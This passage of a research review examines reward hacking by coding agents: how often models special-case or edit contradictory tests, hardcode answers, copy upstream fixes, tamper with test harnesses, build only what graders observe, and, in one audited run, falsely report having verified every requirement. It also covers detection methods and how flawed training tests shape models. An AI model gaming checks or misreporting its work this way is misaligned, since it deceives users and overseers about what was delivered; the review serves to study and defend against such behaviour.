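Several groups have since repeated the experiment with newer models. Ghosh used ImpossibleBench's LiveCodeBench problems, and Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, ran two open-weight models on the same problems. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicts the description.

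| Study | Tasks | Share of runs that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh | LiveCodeBench, one-off | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 43%; Claude Opus 5.5: 6%; Claude Haiku 5.5: 3% |
| Bobadilla and colleagues | LiveCodeBench, both variants | Mistral Large 3: 15%; Qwen3-235B: 9% |
| Ozer and Nti | 20 small Python tasks | Gemini 3.6 Flash: 100%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 86%; Qwen3.7-Plus: 69%; Kimi K3: 69%; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 65%; Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5: 0% |

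Biyani and Dvijotham report a headline figure of 81 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench tasks. None of the three Claude models in Ghosh's study passed a conflicting variant, which a single special case cannot satisfy.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 43 percent of Ghosh's one-off problems but never in Ozer and Nti's 120 runs. The two studies used different problems and prompts, so the reason for the gap is uncertain. It is also hard to say how much models have improved since 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less often than Opus 4.1, but it was tested on short problems and Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 percent of a set of impossible coding problems, and on 20 percent with a prompt that discouraged cheating.

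The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. Ozer and Nti told the agents to implement the function according to its description, but also told them that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, without saying which took priority. When they added a sentence that gave the description priority and allowed agents to report a conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. In 279 runs, the agent left the bad test failing and reported it.

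Other experiments had similar results. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and in 4 of 68 without that sentence. In Ghosh's study, Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 problems under the basic prompt. It cheated on 6 after Ghosh added "This session is recorded", and on 1 after a plain instruction not to special-case tests. It still solved nearly all of the unaltered problems.

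The label "cheating" is more justified in some of these studies than in others, because their prompts differ. ImpossibleBench's main prompt gives clear instructions for handling a bad test. Under Ozer and Nti's original prompt, an agent could argue that the tests were the real standard, and some did so in their reasoning. But in 454 of the 467 runs where the agent cheated, it recognised in its reasoning that the test contradicted the description.

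### Is every pass in ImpossibleBench a cheat?

Zhong and colleagues checked that the reference fix fails the altered tests. This shows that one correct patch fails, but passing requires cheating only if every correct patch fails. Suppose an issue asks for a clear error message without giving the wording, and the altered test requires different words from the original test. The reference fix fails, but a patch that uses the new words would pass and still satisfy the issue. The altered test is then overly specific, but it doesn't contradict the issue.

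Biyani and Dvijotham's analysis suggests how common this might be. They sorted 349 SWE-bench tasks, altered in the same style, by how the changed check relates to the issue. In 251 tasks, the check tested behaviour that the issue specifies. In 47, it tested closely related but unstated behaviour, and in 51, behaviour that the issue does not determine.

Some of the 98 tasks in the last two groups can be passed only with incorrect code. The issue in sympy-13031 is about stacking empty matrices, but the altered check changes the expected value of one entry in a matrix product from 6 to 8. The issue doesn't mention multiplication, yet a patch has to make SymPy multiply incorrectly to pass, and no maintainer would accept such a patch.

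Even if a pass on any of the 98 were innocent, the main result would hold. GPT-5 passed about 265 of the 349 one-off tasks. If ImpossibleBench's tasks divide in the same proportions and GPT-5 passed all 98 of the doubtful ones, it still passed

265 − 98 = 167 of the other 251,

or 67 percent.

Bobadilla and colleagues found four cheating runs in which the agent edited a test file that could not run at all, and they accept that the agent may have been repairing it. Editing such a file breaks the rule against changing tests, but it is weak evidence that the agent wanted to fake a result.

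### What a pass means when the tests are hidden

In ImpossibleBench, the agent usually sees the bad test and then decides what to do. In 16 of the 55 cheating runs in Ghosh's records, Sonnet 5.5 or another Claude model wrote a special case for the bad test into its first version of the code, before running any tests.

An agent working on SWE-bench or SWE-Bench Pro doesn't face a decision about whether to cheat. On the flipt task, it reads that a check should mean "is not one of", writes that check and fails, without ever learning that a test required the opposite. Its failure doesn't show that it resisted cheating, so we can't use ImpossibleBench's rates to infer how many passes on an ordinary benchmark come from cheating.

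A pass on a contradictory task is more suspicious when the tests are hidden, because an agent that can't see them is unlikely to aim for the wrong behaviour unless it remembers the original fix or finds it during the task. ImpossibleBench's experiment with hidden tests gives a baseline for how often agents pass without that advantage. Its altered tests are new and reject the original fix, so knowing the fix doesn't help, and agents almost never passed. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the few passes came from solutions general enough to cope with unexpected tests. In a natural contradiction like flipt's, the original fix does pass, so an agent that knows it can pass too.

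A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this changes the meaning of a pass. Suppose that an agent knows the published fix for one task in ten, and that it passes 90 percent of the time when it does. On a contradictory task, suppose it passes only 2 percent of the time otherwise. The chance that a given pass came from knowing the fix is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 83 percent.

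Now suppose that the test only contains an unstated requirement, which 30 percent of the agent's own fixes happen to meet. The same calculation gives 25 percent. Passing is therefore fairly strong evidence of memory or leakage in the first kind of task, but only weak evidence in the second.

The 2 percent could be too low for some natural contradictions. Flipt's developers mistakenly made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and an agent could easily do the same by copying the "is one of" check and forgetting to reverse it. Passing is better evidence of cheating when the contradiction takes an odd and specific error to satisfy.

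Copying is also more harmful in these tasks. A copied reference fix normally gives the user working code, but here it includes the developers' mistake. A benchmark's makers could leave a few contradictory tasks out of the score and use them to detect copying, since an agent that repeatedly passes them probably has access to the original fixes.

### Proving a contradiction before anyone attempts the task

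An agent that can't see the tests can't report a contradiction, so someone else has to find it first. This should be easier than finding an overly specific test, because it doesn't require judging what a reasonable developer might have written. Biyani and Dvijotham's program, SpecGuard, tries to prove that a contradiction exists.

One model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a small program in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A second model translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. Lean then checks whether the intended behaviour fails any of the translated tests. In django-14373, for instance, years should have four digits, so the year 1 becomes "0001". The altered test requires "001", and Lean confirms that the intended behaviour fails it.

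With GPT-5.6 Sol in all three roles, SpecGuard proved a contradiction in 51.1 percent of the altered SWE-bench tasks and found one in about 6 percent more without fully proving it. It wrongly cleared 8.1 percent and gave no verdict on the rest. When asked only to judge each task, the same model wrongly cleared 39.8 percent. On the 22 natural cases from GitHub, SpecGuard found nine contradictions and proved eight of them.

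A proof is reliable only if the translation behind it is accurate. Biyani and Dvijotham had 60 proofs checked by hand, and 52 represented the task faithfully. The method also has trouble with vague descriptions. The Lean program gives exactly one output for each input, so if the description allows several, the first model has to choose one. A test that requires a different permitted output would then seem to contradict the description, although it only demands something the description doesn't specify. SpecGuard reported contradictions in 6 percent of the unaltered tasks. The researchers count these as false alarms, but some may be caused by overly specific tests.

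## How can a legitimate match be told from gaming?

Suppose an agent's patch for pylint-4551 passes the hidden tests and contains a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the tests import but the issue never mentions. The passing grade doesn't show whether the match is legitimate, but four questions about the patch can help.

- Does it solve the problem in the description?
- Where did the unstated detail come from?
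- Does the code that supplies the detail do anything for a user, or does it only satisfy the grader?
- Would the agent have written that code if nobody were going to grade it?

For a plain fix or a blatant cheat, all four answers usually point the same way. On underspecified tasks they often don't.

### Four ways to meet an unstated requirement

Suppose the neighbouring helper functions in pylint all have names that begin with `get_`, and the agent follows that convention. It still needs some luck to guess the rest of the name, but nothing about the patch is suspicious.

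An agent might instead write the function once and add five aliases for it, such as `get_type_hint` and `read_annotation`, in case a test imports one of them. Pyreverse would still draw the right diagram, and the agent would have copied nothing. But no other code would call the extra names, and a maintainer would probably ask the agent to delete them. Aliases can be useful in a public library, where projects often keep an old name working after they rename a function.

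GPT-5.2 supplied Django's `edit_only` parameter from memory. The addition was useful, because Django later released the same parameter, so the only doubt is about its source.

Copying the upstream fix also gives the user working code. Outside a benchmark, a developer who finds that a project has already fixed a bug would normally use that fix.

| Case | Solves the stated problem? | Source of the detail | Who benefits from the code? | Written without a grader? |
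|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a naming convention | Yes | The repository | Users and maintainers | Probably |
| Adding several aliases | Yes | Guesswork | Usually only the grader | Almost certainly not |
| Supplying a remembered parameter | Yes | Training | Users | Unclear |
| Copying the upstream fix | Usually | The published answer | Users | Quite possibly |

The aliases look bad because of whom they serve and the copied fix because of where it came from, so asking only one of those questions would miss one of the two cases. Which question matters depends on the purpose. The copied fix is acceptable to someone who wants working software, but not to someone measuring programming ability. The last question matters most for deciding whether to trust an agent with work that nobody will check.

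### Where researchers draw the line

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) audits 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro. It treats a pass as legitimate unless a language-model judge finds evidence against it. A pass is "unearned" if the run does not show the ability that the task should measure. To call it a violation, the judge also needs evidence that the agent knowingly used a specific way around the task and that this affected, or was intended to affect, the grade.

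By this standard, copying the upstream fix is a violation. Using the remembered parameter would at most count as unearned, because the researchers list "unexpected knowledge" as a warning sign that does not prove a violation by itself. The aliases don't clearly fit any of their categories.

Another approach is to judge the agent's actions and ignore the result. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts an agent that edits the tests as hacking even if its answer is correct, but does not count one that only reads them. This rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't help with the four cases above, since none of them requires editing a test.

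*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) covers harder cases. It gave agents 154 programming contest problems along with most of the tests, which the agents could read and edit. In one problem, the tests required a different number of decimal places for each answer. An agent calculated each answer properly, checked whether it was close to a value in the tests, and printed it in the expected format. The paper does not count this as hacking, because only the formatting was arbitrary. In another problem, the tests wrongly accepted 0 as a positive integer, and GPT-5 added special logic to match them. The paper counts this as hacking, because GPT-5 chose to pass the tests rather than write a correct program.

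In both cases, the extra code was there only to pass the grading. The deciding factor was whether the program still did what the problem asked. By that reasoning, the aliases would also be acceptable, though slightly inelegant.

People who share a definition can still apply it differently. Two members of Luo's team independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 of them. They put most of the runs in the same category, so much of that agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25. The same person was stricter in every disagreement. The automated judges matched all 31 verdicts on which the two people fully agreed, but those were presumably the easier cases.

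### Is it gaming to think about the hidden tests?

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, lists seven "hacking-susceptible" behaviours in coding agents. One is evaluator-aware patching, in which the agent reasons about hidden tests or the grader when deciding on its final patch. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared when a Qwen model worked on training tasks, and how often the runs with that behaviour passed.

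| Behaviour | Example | Share of runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-test overfitting | Fitting the code to the inputs in a visible test | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Repository-history mining | Searching the project's saved changes for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | Keeping a change because of how the grader may work | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | Changing settings that control which tests run | 8.3% | 41.5% |
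| External fix lookup | Searching the web for the exact title of the issue | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Solution artifact retrieval | Downloading the original pull request's changes | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Test-oracle tampering | Weakening the checks in a test | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| All runs | | | 60.0% |

In the Qwen Team's example of evaluator-aware patching, an agent working on Flipt was deciding whether to undo its changes to a test file. Undoing them would make the local tests fail, but the agent thought that the grader might use its own copy of the tests. The Qwen Team objects that such an agent is trying to anticipate the benchmark instead of meeting the product's requirements. This fairly describes the agent's reasoning, but the decision affected only a test file, not how Flipt would work for a user.

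Runs with evaluator-aware patching passed slightly less often than average, so there is no sign that it helped. But agents may think about the grader mainly when they are stuck, which would lower the pass rate even if the thinking was useful. The figures also don't separate out tasks with unstated requirements, where anticipating the tests should help most.

Much of this reasoning about hidden tests can reasonably be called ordinary engineering. Developers read a project's tests to learn its conventions, and they try to predict what a reviewer will ask for. An agent that expects a hidden test for the new behaviour is also correct. On a task like pylint-4551, guessing what the developers' tests import may be the only honest way to pass.

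Concern is most justified when thinking about the tests leads an agent to do less of what the user asked. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library in Angular, a framework for web interfaces. The tests ran on a demo page that was supposed to use the library. In some runs, the agent could run the 222 tests and see which ones failed, but could not see the tests' code.

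In the six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. Of the 12 runs with access, 11 passed at least 221. But in seven of those, the agent put some of the tested behaviour directly into the demo page, leaving that part of the library missing or unused. In one of the seven, a GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

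The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the library. When they disabled column resizing in one GPT-5.5 library, all 29 resizing tests still passed because the demo page handled the resizing itself. The same change to a Claude Opus 4.7 library made 12 of the 29 fail. This method can also be used to check an alias or function that an agent has written. If removing it affects only a hidden test, the agent probably wrote it for the grader.

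Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and the agents did not exploit a fault in them. But the task asked for a library, and several agents passed grading without delivering a complete one. If gaming means passing without doing what the task asked, these runs count as gaming.

The same experiment comes close to showing whether an agent would have written the code without a grader in view, since the agents built such demo pages only when they could use the tests. Such comparisons may become more important, because *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that reasoning about graders became more common in successive versions of the model line that produced o3. Those versions rarely recognised that their preferences were being tested and then chose against the stated grader, though GPT-5.5 did so more often.

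If an agent reasons about hidden tests, its patch is worth inspecting, but the reasoning alone is weak evidence of gaming. Much the same reasoning can lead an agent to improve the software by handling an extra edge case because a test might cover it, or to make the software worse by skipping part of the request because no test will cover it.

### How flawed tests make honest work look like hacking

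*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures hacking without reading an agent's reasoning. It has 30 large programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. While working, the agent can run a set of tests that check features one at a time. A second set, hidden from the agent, tests those features in combination. The "reward hacking gap" is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

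If the hidden tests contain unstated requirements, an honest program will also show a gap. Let u be the share of hidden tests with such a requirement, and m the chance that an honest program happens to meet it. A program that is otherwise perfect will then have a gap of

u × (1 − m).

If 10 percent of the hidden tests require an unstated detail and legitimate programs match it 30 percent of the time, those programs will still show a gap of 0.10 × 0.70, or 7 percentage points.

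To guard against this, Zhao and colleagues designed the hidden tests to add no requirements and only combine features that the description already covers. The description tells the agent to expect such combinations. They also wrote a reference implementation for each task that passes both sets of tests. This proves that the tests can be passed but not that they are fair, since SWE-bench's reference fixes pass its tests too, and many of those tests are unfair. The main protection is therefore the careful design of the hidden tests.

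Even with fair tests, a gap between visible and hidden test scores can come from incomplete work. The researchers tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, using a different set of tests. It passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Of the 299 hidden tests, 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The compiler failed about 50 hidden tests. It handled more than 97 percent of valid programs correctly, so at most about 7 of those failures came from the other 238 tests, and at least about 43 were invalid programs that it accepted.

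Zhao and colleagues present this as reward hacking in human-guided development. A C compiler should reject invalid programs, so the tests seem fair. But nobody built the compiler to pass SpecBench's visible tests, so gaming them can't explain the gap. A simpler explanation is that the compiler's developers had never tested it on invalid programs.

The researchers accept a similar explanation for the most common failure they found, in which features work separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests and 35 percent of the hidden ones, and they say the agent was not deliberately hacking. Another agent, which was supposed to build a compiler, clearly was hacking. It wrote a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to their stored outputs, and it passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden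 scores is useful for finding runs like this, but someone still has to read the code to tell a cheat from an unfinished program.

Flawed tests can also cause gaming that would not otherwise occur. In nine of the EvilGenie problems, the tests reject valid answers or contradict the problem statement. One problem's tests accept only the pair (20250126, 1), although any positive integer would be valid as the first number. OpenAI's Codex agent hardcoded test answers in four of these nine problems, but in only one of the other 145.

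Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but a calculation shows how much this could matter. If 23 percent of a benchmark's tasks had flaws like these, and Codex behaved the same way on them, its overall rate would be

0.23 × 44.4 + 0.77 × 0.7 ≈ 10.8 percent,

compared with 0.7 percent on a benchmark without them. This applies only when agents can see the tests, as they could here.

Two SWE-Bench Pro runs in the audit by Luo and colleagues show how a flawed task can leave an agent without a clearly acceptable choice. In both, the task description conflicted with an existing test the agent could see. In a Flipt task, the description required a version field to default to "1.0", but the test required it to be empty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed the default to satisfy the test, then reported that it had verified every requirement. This was labeled a violation. In a task from Proton's webclients,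 Claude Opus 4.5 followed the description and disclosed that one test still failed. One judge considered the pass unearned because the agent had not resolved the ambiguity, while another considered it legitimate. The final label was unearned.

The false report makes the Flipt run worse. But the other agent did what a careful developer would do with nobody to ask, and it still received a bad mark. Audits of gaming would be more reliable if they first removed tasks whose descriptions and tests disagree.

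### How gaming can look like skill

Flawed tasks can also make an agent look better than it is. *The Verification Horizon* describes a training task whose description is only "Code to delete a dataset", but whose test requires an exact output message that includes a typo. An agent that passes without having seen the test has most likely seen the original code, unless the same typo appears elsewhere in the repository. A leaderboard would still count this pass the same as any other.

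Luo and colleagues' results suggest how such passes could distort a comparison between models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed only 36 of 49 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that its predecessor, Fable 5, had passed. The audit had classified Fable 5's pass as a violation in 12 of the 13 tasks that Fable 5.1 failed, and most of the violations involved copying solutions from the project's history. The lower score therefore may not mean that the newer model was worse at programming.

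The researchers don't report whether those 12 tasks had unstated requirements, which would help explain why Fable 5.1 failed them. They also warn that the two models may not have had the same access to the network and the project's history, so the drop in copying doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 was less willing to copy.

### Checks that can separate the cases

**Regrading patches under loosened tests** removes the advantage of knowing an arbitrary detail. In Aggarwal and Hu's results, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 372 Verified tasks and GPT-5.2 solved 359 when each ran in nearly the same simple agent. Counting every patch that passed the loosened tests would raise the totals to 420 and 419, so most of Opus 4.5's lead may have come from meeting unstated requirements more often. Regrading can't show whether Opus 4.5 inferred, guessed or remembered those requirements, and some of the newly accepted patches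 may be wrong.

**Rerunning the agent without network access** shows how much it depended on looking things up. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the upstream fix in 312 of 439 runs, while those using Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Among the DeepSeek and Qwen runs, 96 percent of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71 percent of those that never used the network. The researchers discarded all of these pass rates and blocked network access, because the prompt alone had not been enough.

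Rerunning an old exploit after a repair can miss other copies of the answer. Luo and colleagues removed the fix from one task's history and confirmed that the agent's original command no longer worked. In one of seven new attempts, however, the agent found a copy of a withheld test elsewhere on the system. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend fresh attempts after every repair. Even a perfect block doesn't remove answers the model has memorized, and it may also remove documentation that a developer could legitimately use.

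**Adding the missing detail to the description** shows how often an agent already supplied it. Aggarwal and Hu suggest measuring how much agents improve when told what the tests expect. If an agent supplies the missing detail unprompted with probability k and gets everything else right with independent probability a, it passes with probability ka before the addition and a afterwards. Dividing the first pass rate by the second therefore gives k. An agent that goes from 24 to 80 percent had supplied the detail about 30 percent of the time, and one that scores 80 percent both times must have supplied it every time.

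This estimate assumes that the new text helps with nothing else, which is doubtful if the text also reveals part of the design. A high k also doesn't identify the source. To test for memory, one could change the hidden test to require a different but equally natural function name, without telling the agent. An agent that was guessing should do about as well as before, while one that remembered the original fix should do worse. However, it is hard to find a name that is equally natural.

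In a related experiment, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap for the SQL database task fell from 35 to 9 points, which suggests that the agents had mostly lacked information. For the C compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points, so more information did not help.

**Reading the agent's record** can show directly where a matching patch came from. Luo and colleagues scan each run for commands that search the project's history or contact outside websites, then compare what the agent saw with what it submitted. In one task from the automation tool Ansible, an agent opened the upstream fix and submitted a patch whose identifiers, such as function and variable names, overlapped with the fix's by 78 percent. Two fixes for the same problem normally share some identifiers, but the command that opened the fix leaves little doubt that the agent drew on it.

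An agent that recalls a solution from memory leaves no command as evidence, and it doesn't always write down where an idea came from. Judges can also miss gaming if they aren't shown what the tests require. Many of the EvilGenie judges overlooked GPT-5's special logic for the faulty test, probably because they were given the problem and the code but not the tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes judges that examine the agent and the task together. When a pass looks suspicious, they check whether the solution exploited a gap in the tests and whether the hidden tests required assumptions that the task did not support.

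## What do flawed tasks teach a model trained on them?

Training involves too many graded attempts for anyone to inspect each suspicious pass. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran fairly small experiments in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, but hidden tests still graded 10,240 attempts in each training run, and almost any of those grades could change the model.

### Training sets made from pull requests

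Training tasks usually come from the same source as the benchmarks. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran SWE-bench's extraction script on other Python projects. They spent about 200 hours setting up software environments and kept 2,438 tasks from 11 projects. As with SWE-bench, they ran only the reference fix against the tests. Only a subset of 230 tasks excludes poorly described issues and tests that check error messages.

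In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automated the environments too and collected 21,336 tasks. They dropped pull requests linked to several issues, a rule that would have excluded sympy-18199. They also trained a model on the labels from OpenAI's screening to score each task. On labels it had not seen, the model was right 79 percent of the time about the clarity of the issue and 67 percent about the tests. Always guessing the more common label would have been right 80 and 56 percent of the time, so the clarity score adds little. The scores come with the tasks, and users decide what to filter.

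The successor, *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), has 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. Three language models read each issue, and the task was removed if any of them flagged it, which cut the pool by about 20 percent. The filter may still miss many underspecified issues. In a test against OpenAI's labels, the chosen prompt caught only 10 percent of the issues that annotators had considered underspecified, although 83 percent of its flags were correct. Tasks whose tests require names that the issue doesn't state stay in the set with a warning label.

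### How many training tasks are flawed

Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym by running patches against its tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol first rated every check in the FAIL_TO_PASS tests. If either model flagged a check, agents built on both models wrote patches that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in the detail that the check tested. They counted a task as flawed only if such a patch failed the tests and the model that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the issue.

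By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55 percent) have tests that reject correct fixes. That is more than twice the rate Aggarwal and Hu's judges found in SWE-bench Verified, but close to the 61 percent of original SWE-bench tasks in which at least one of OpenAI's annotators doubted the tests. Human labels from Wang and colleagues' work on PAIChecker support the audit, which faulted 82 percent of the tasks labeled as going beyond the issue and 37 percent of the others.

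*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 17,861 tasks from three other collections, including SWE-rebench V2. Its judging agent rejected 4,028 because the tests were too strict or checked something else. In another 1,233, the tests were usable but required behaviour the issue never mentioned. These two groups are 29 percent of the pool. Another 5,351 tasks had tests so loose that a plausible but wrong patch passed.

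### From a grade to a change in the model

Many of these projects train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the tests give each attempt a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

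Suppose a model attempts a task like pylint-4551 eight times. One attempt is correct and names the helper function `get_annotation`, a name the model recalls from the original fix. Six are correct but use other names, and one is wrong. Only the attempt that uses `get_annotation` passes the tests. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65, and every failing attempt gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38.

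| Attempt | Number | Advantage with the unfair test | Advantage with a fair test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the recalled name | 1 | +2.65 | +0.38 |
| Correct, with another name | 6 | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| Wrong | 1 | −0.38 | −2.65 |

With a fair test, the strongest signal would push the model away from the wrong patch. With the unfair test, the strongest signal pushes it towards the attempt that recalled the name, and the six good patches are discouraged exactly as much as the bad one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, explains that some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. In those versions, the advantages are +0.875 for the attempt that recalled the name and −0.125 for each of the other seven, so the pattern is the same.

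If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the task uses computing time without teaching the model anything. An unfair test therefore does the most harm when models pass it occasionally. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of passing, a group of eight contains both passes and failures only 8 percent of the time. If each has a 10 percent chance, that rises to 57 percent.

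Pan and colleagues used a simpler method that trains the model to imitate successful attempts and ignores the rest. It doesn't penalise the six good patches, but the only patch the model learns to imitate from this task is the one with the recalled name.

### The flawed tasks that shape the model

Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by training Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 512 SWE-Gym tasks. The audit had found flaws in 142 of them. Before this training, the model had solved 85 of the flawed tasks in some but not all of its eight attempts, and had never solved the other 57.

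| Flawed tasks | Share of the training set | Share of the groups that could change the model |
|---|---|---|
| Never solved before training (57) | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| Sometimes solved before training (85) | 16.6% | 19.5% |

Developers often assume that tasks a model never solves are too hard, and drop them. In this training set, dropping them would remove 40 percent of the flawed tasks but only 4 percent of the training signal that comes from flawed tasks.

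The 19.5 percent figure is probably too high. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the disputed requirements without knowing the verdicts. On tasks the model sometimes solved, both agreed the requirement was open in 25 of 37 cases (68 percent). If the rest were false alarms, the share would be about 13 percent. Counting only the flaws both language models confirmed gives a similar share, 12.2 percent.

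Some of the failed attempts in these groups were not correct fixes. The researchers could switch off all the disputed checks on 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks, and when they regraded the failed attempts on those tasks, 30 percent passed.

### The case for treating the errors as noise

Wrong grades need not teach a model anything wrong. Suppose that, in the example above, a fault in the grader lets only one of the seven correct patches pass, chosen at random each time. Each correct patch then has an average advantage of

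(1/7) × 2.65 + (6/7) × (−0.38) ≈ +0.05,

while the wrong patch still gets −0.38. The grader makes just as many mistakes as before, but over many groups the model moves towards correct patches of every kind. Learning is slow because the average push is small.

Experiments with random errors mostly support this. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model trained with reversed grades on 40 percent of its questions reached 72 percent accuracy on a set of maths problems, compared with 76 percent when all the grades were correct. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, reaches a similar conclusion about training on code. When they reversed all the grades in up to 15 percent of groups, the best result stayed within 2 points of training without errors, but reversing 10 percent of individual grades lowered the result by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

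Heavier noise does lasting damage under a fixed training budget. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures a grader's quality as

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate,

and predicts that random errors slow learning in proportion to J. In its Python experiments, a model trained with J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when false rejections predominated, 14.6 when false acceptances did, and 20.8 with a perfect grader.

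The averaging argument depends on the errors being unrelated to how a patch is written. A test that imports `get_annotation` rejects the same correct patches every time, so more attempts don't cancel the error. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a sentence quoted in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026): "real verifiers have asymmetric errors and persistent biases."

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on decimal sums using graders they had built with such biases. One grader rejected every correct answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly everything, but the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to repeat English words in a way that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. The consistent false rejections delayed learning, as random ones do, but they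 also left each model with a habit unrelated to arithmetic.

### Learning to write what the developers wrote

A model can get past a grader that rejects English with a single habit, but unstated requirements differ from task to task, so no particular name or phrase will satisfy them all. The original developers' version passes in every task, and a model could learn to aim for that version.

For example, Zhang and colleagues' records include a group of eight attempts at pandas-53409, a request to deprecate one way of passing JSON text to the pandas data analysis library. The issue doesn't specify the wording of the warning, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts added a warning. The two that reproduced the developers' sentence passed, and four others failed only because their wording differed. By the formula above, each pass gets +1.73 and each of those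 four failures gets −0.58.

An unfair test can also reward doing more than the user asked. In moto-5137, a task from a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing, the hidden test covers a second function that the issue does not mention. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 did what the issue asked and earned no reward. The only rewarded attempt went beyond the request.

These records show what training rewarded, but not what the model learned. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the model became more likely to reproduce developers' code on new tasks. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that they used to monitor progress, the model trained on the original tasks peaked at 52.5 percent after 30 steps and fell to 48.0 percent by step 80, while a model trained on audited tasks finished at 53.0 percent. Increasing imitation of developers' code could explain this decline,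 but so could many other things.

Some imitation is also desirable, such as following a project's conventions. The doubtful part is recalling a sentence that nothing in the repository suggests.

### Learning to serve the grader

Reinforcement learning can teach models to game tests. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team trained a model on repository tasks with and without a monitor that penalised shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. Without the monitor, the rate of passes without shortcuts dropped sharply on three benchmarks late in training, while the overall pass rate stayed high. By the end, 28.57 percent of all attempts passed using a shortcut.

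When Egashira and colleagues trained a model with a grader that accepted any response containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text with made-up results. Its final accuracy was 0.6 percent, against 85.6 percent with a correct grader. Loose tests don't always have this effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used the faulty tests that came with an existing set of small Python problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, these tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but didn't change accuracy on new problems.

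All of this evidence concerns leaked answers and graders that accept too much, so it bears only indirectly on overly specific tests. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Wu and Tang in which a model could overwrite its own grader. The model's early attempts to cheat failed and it gave up, but it later tried again and succeeded, most readily when honest work seldom earned a reward. Overly specific tests also make rewards for honest work scarce, so they might encourage gaming in the same way. They might also reward a model for adding aliases in case one matches, though none of these studies reports this.

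No published experiment appears to have varied the share of overly specific tests in a training set and measured how often the resulting models gamed their grader. Zhang and colleagues came closest. They compared models trained on a set in which 28 percent of the tasks were flawed with models trained on an audited set, but measured only how many new tasks each model solved.

### What helps

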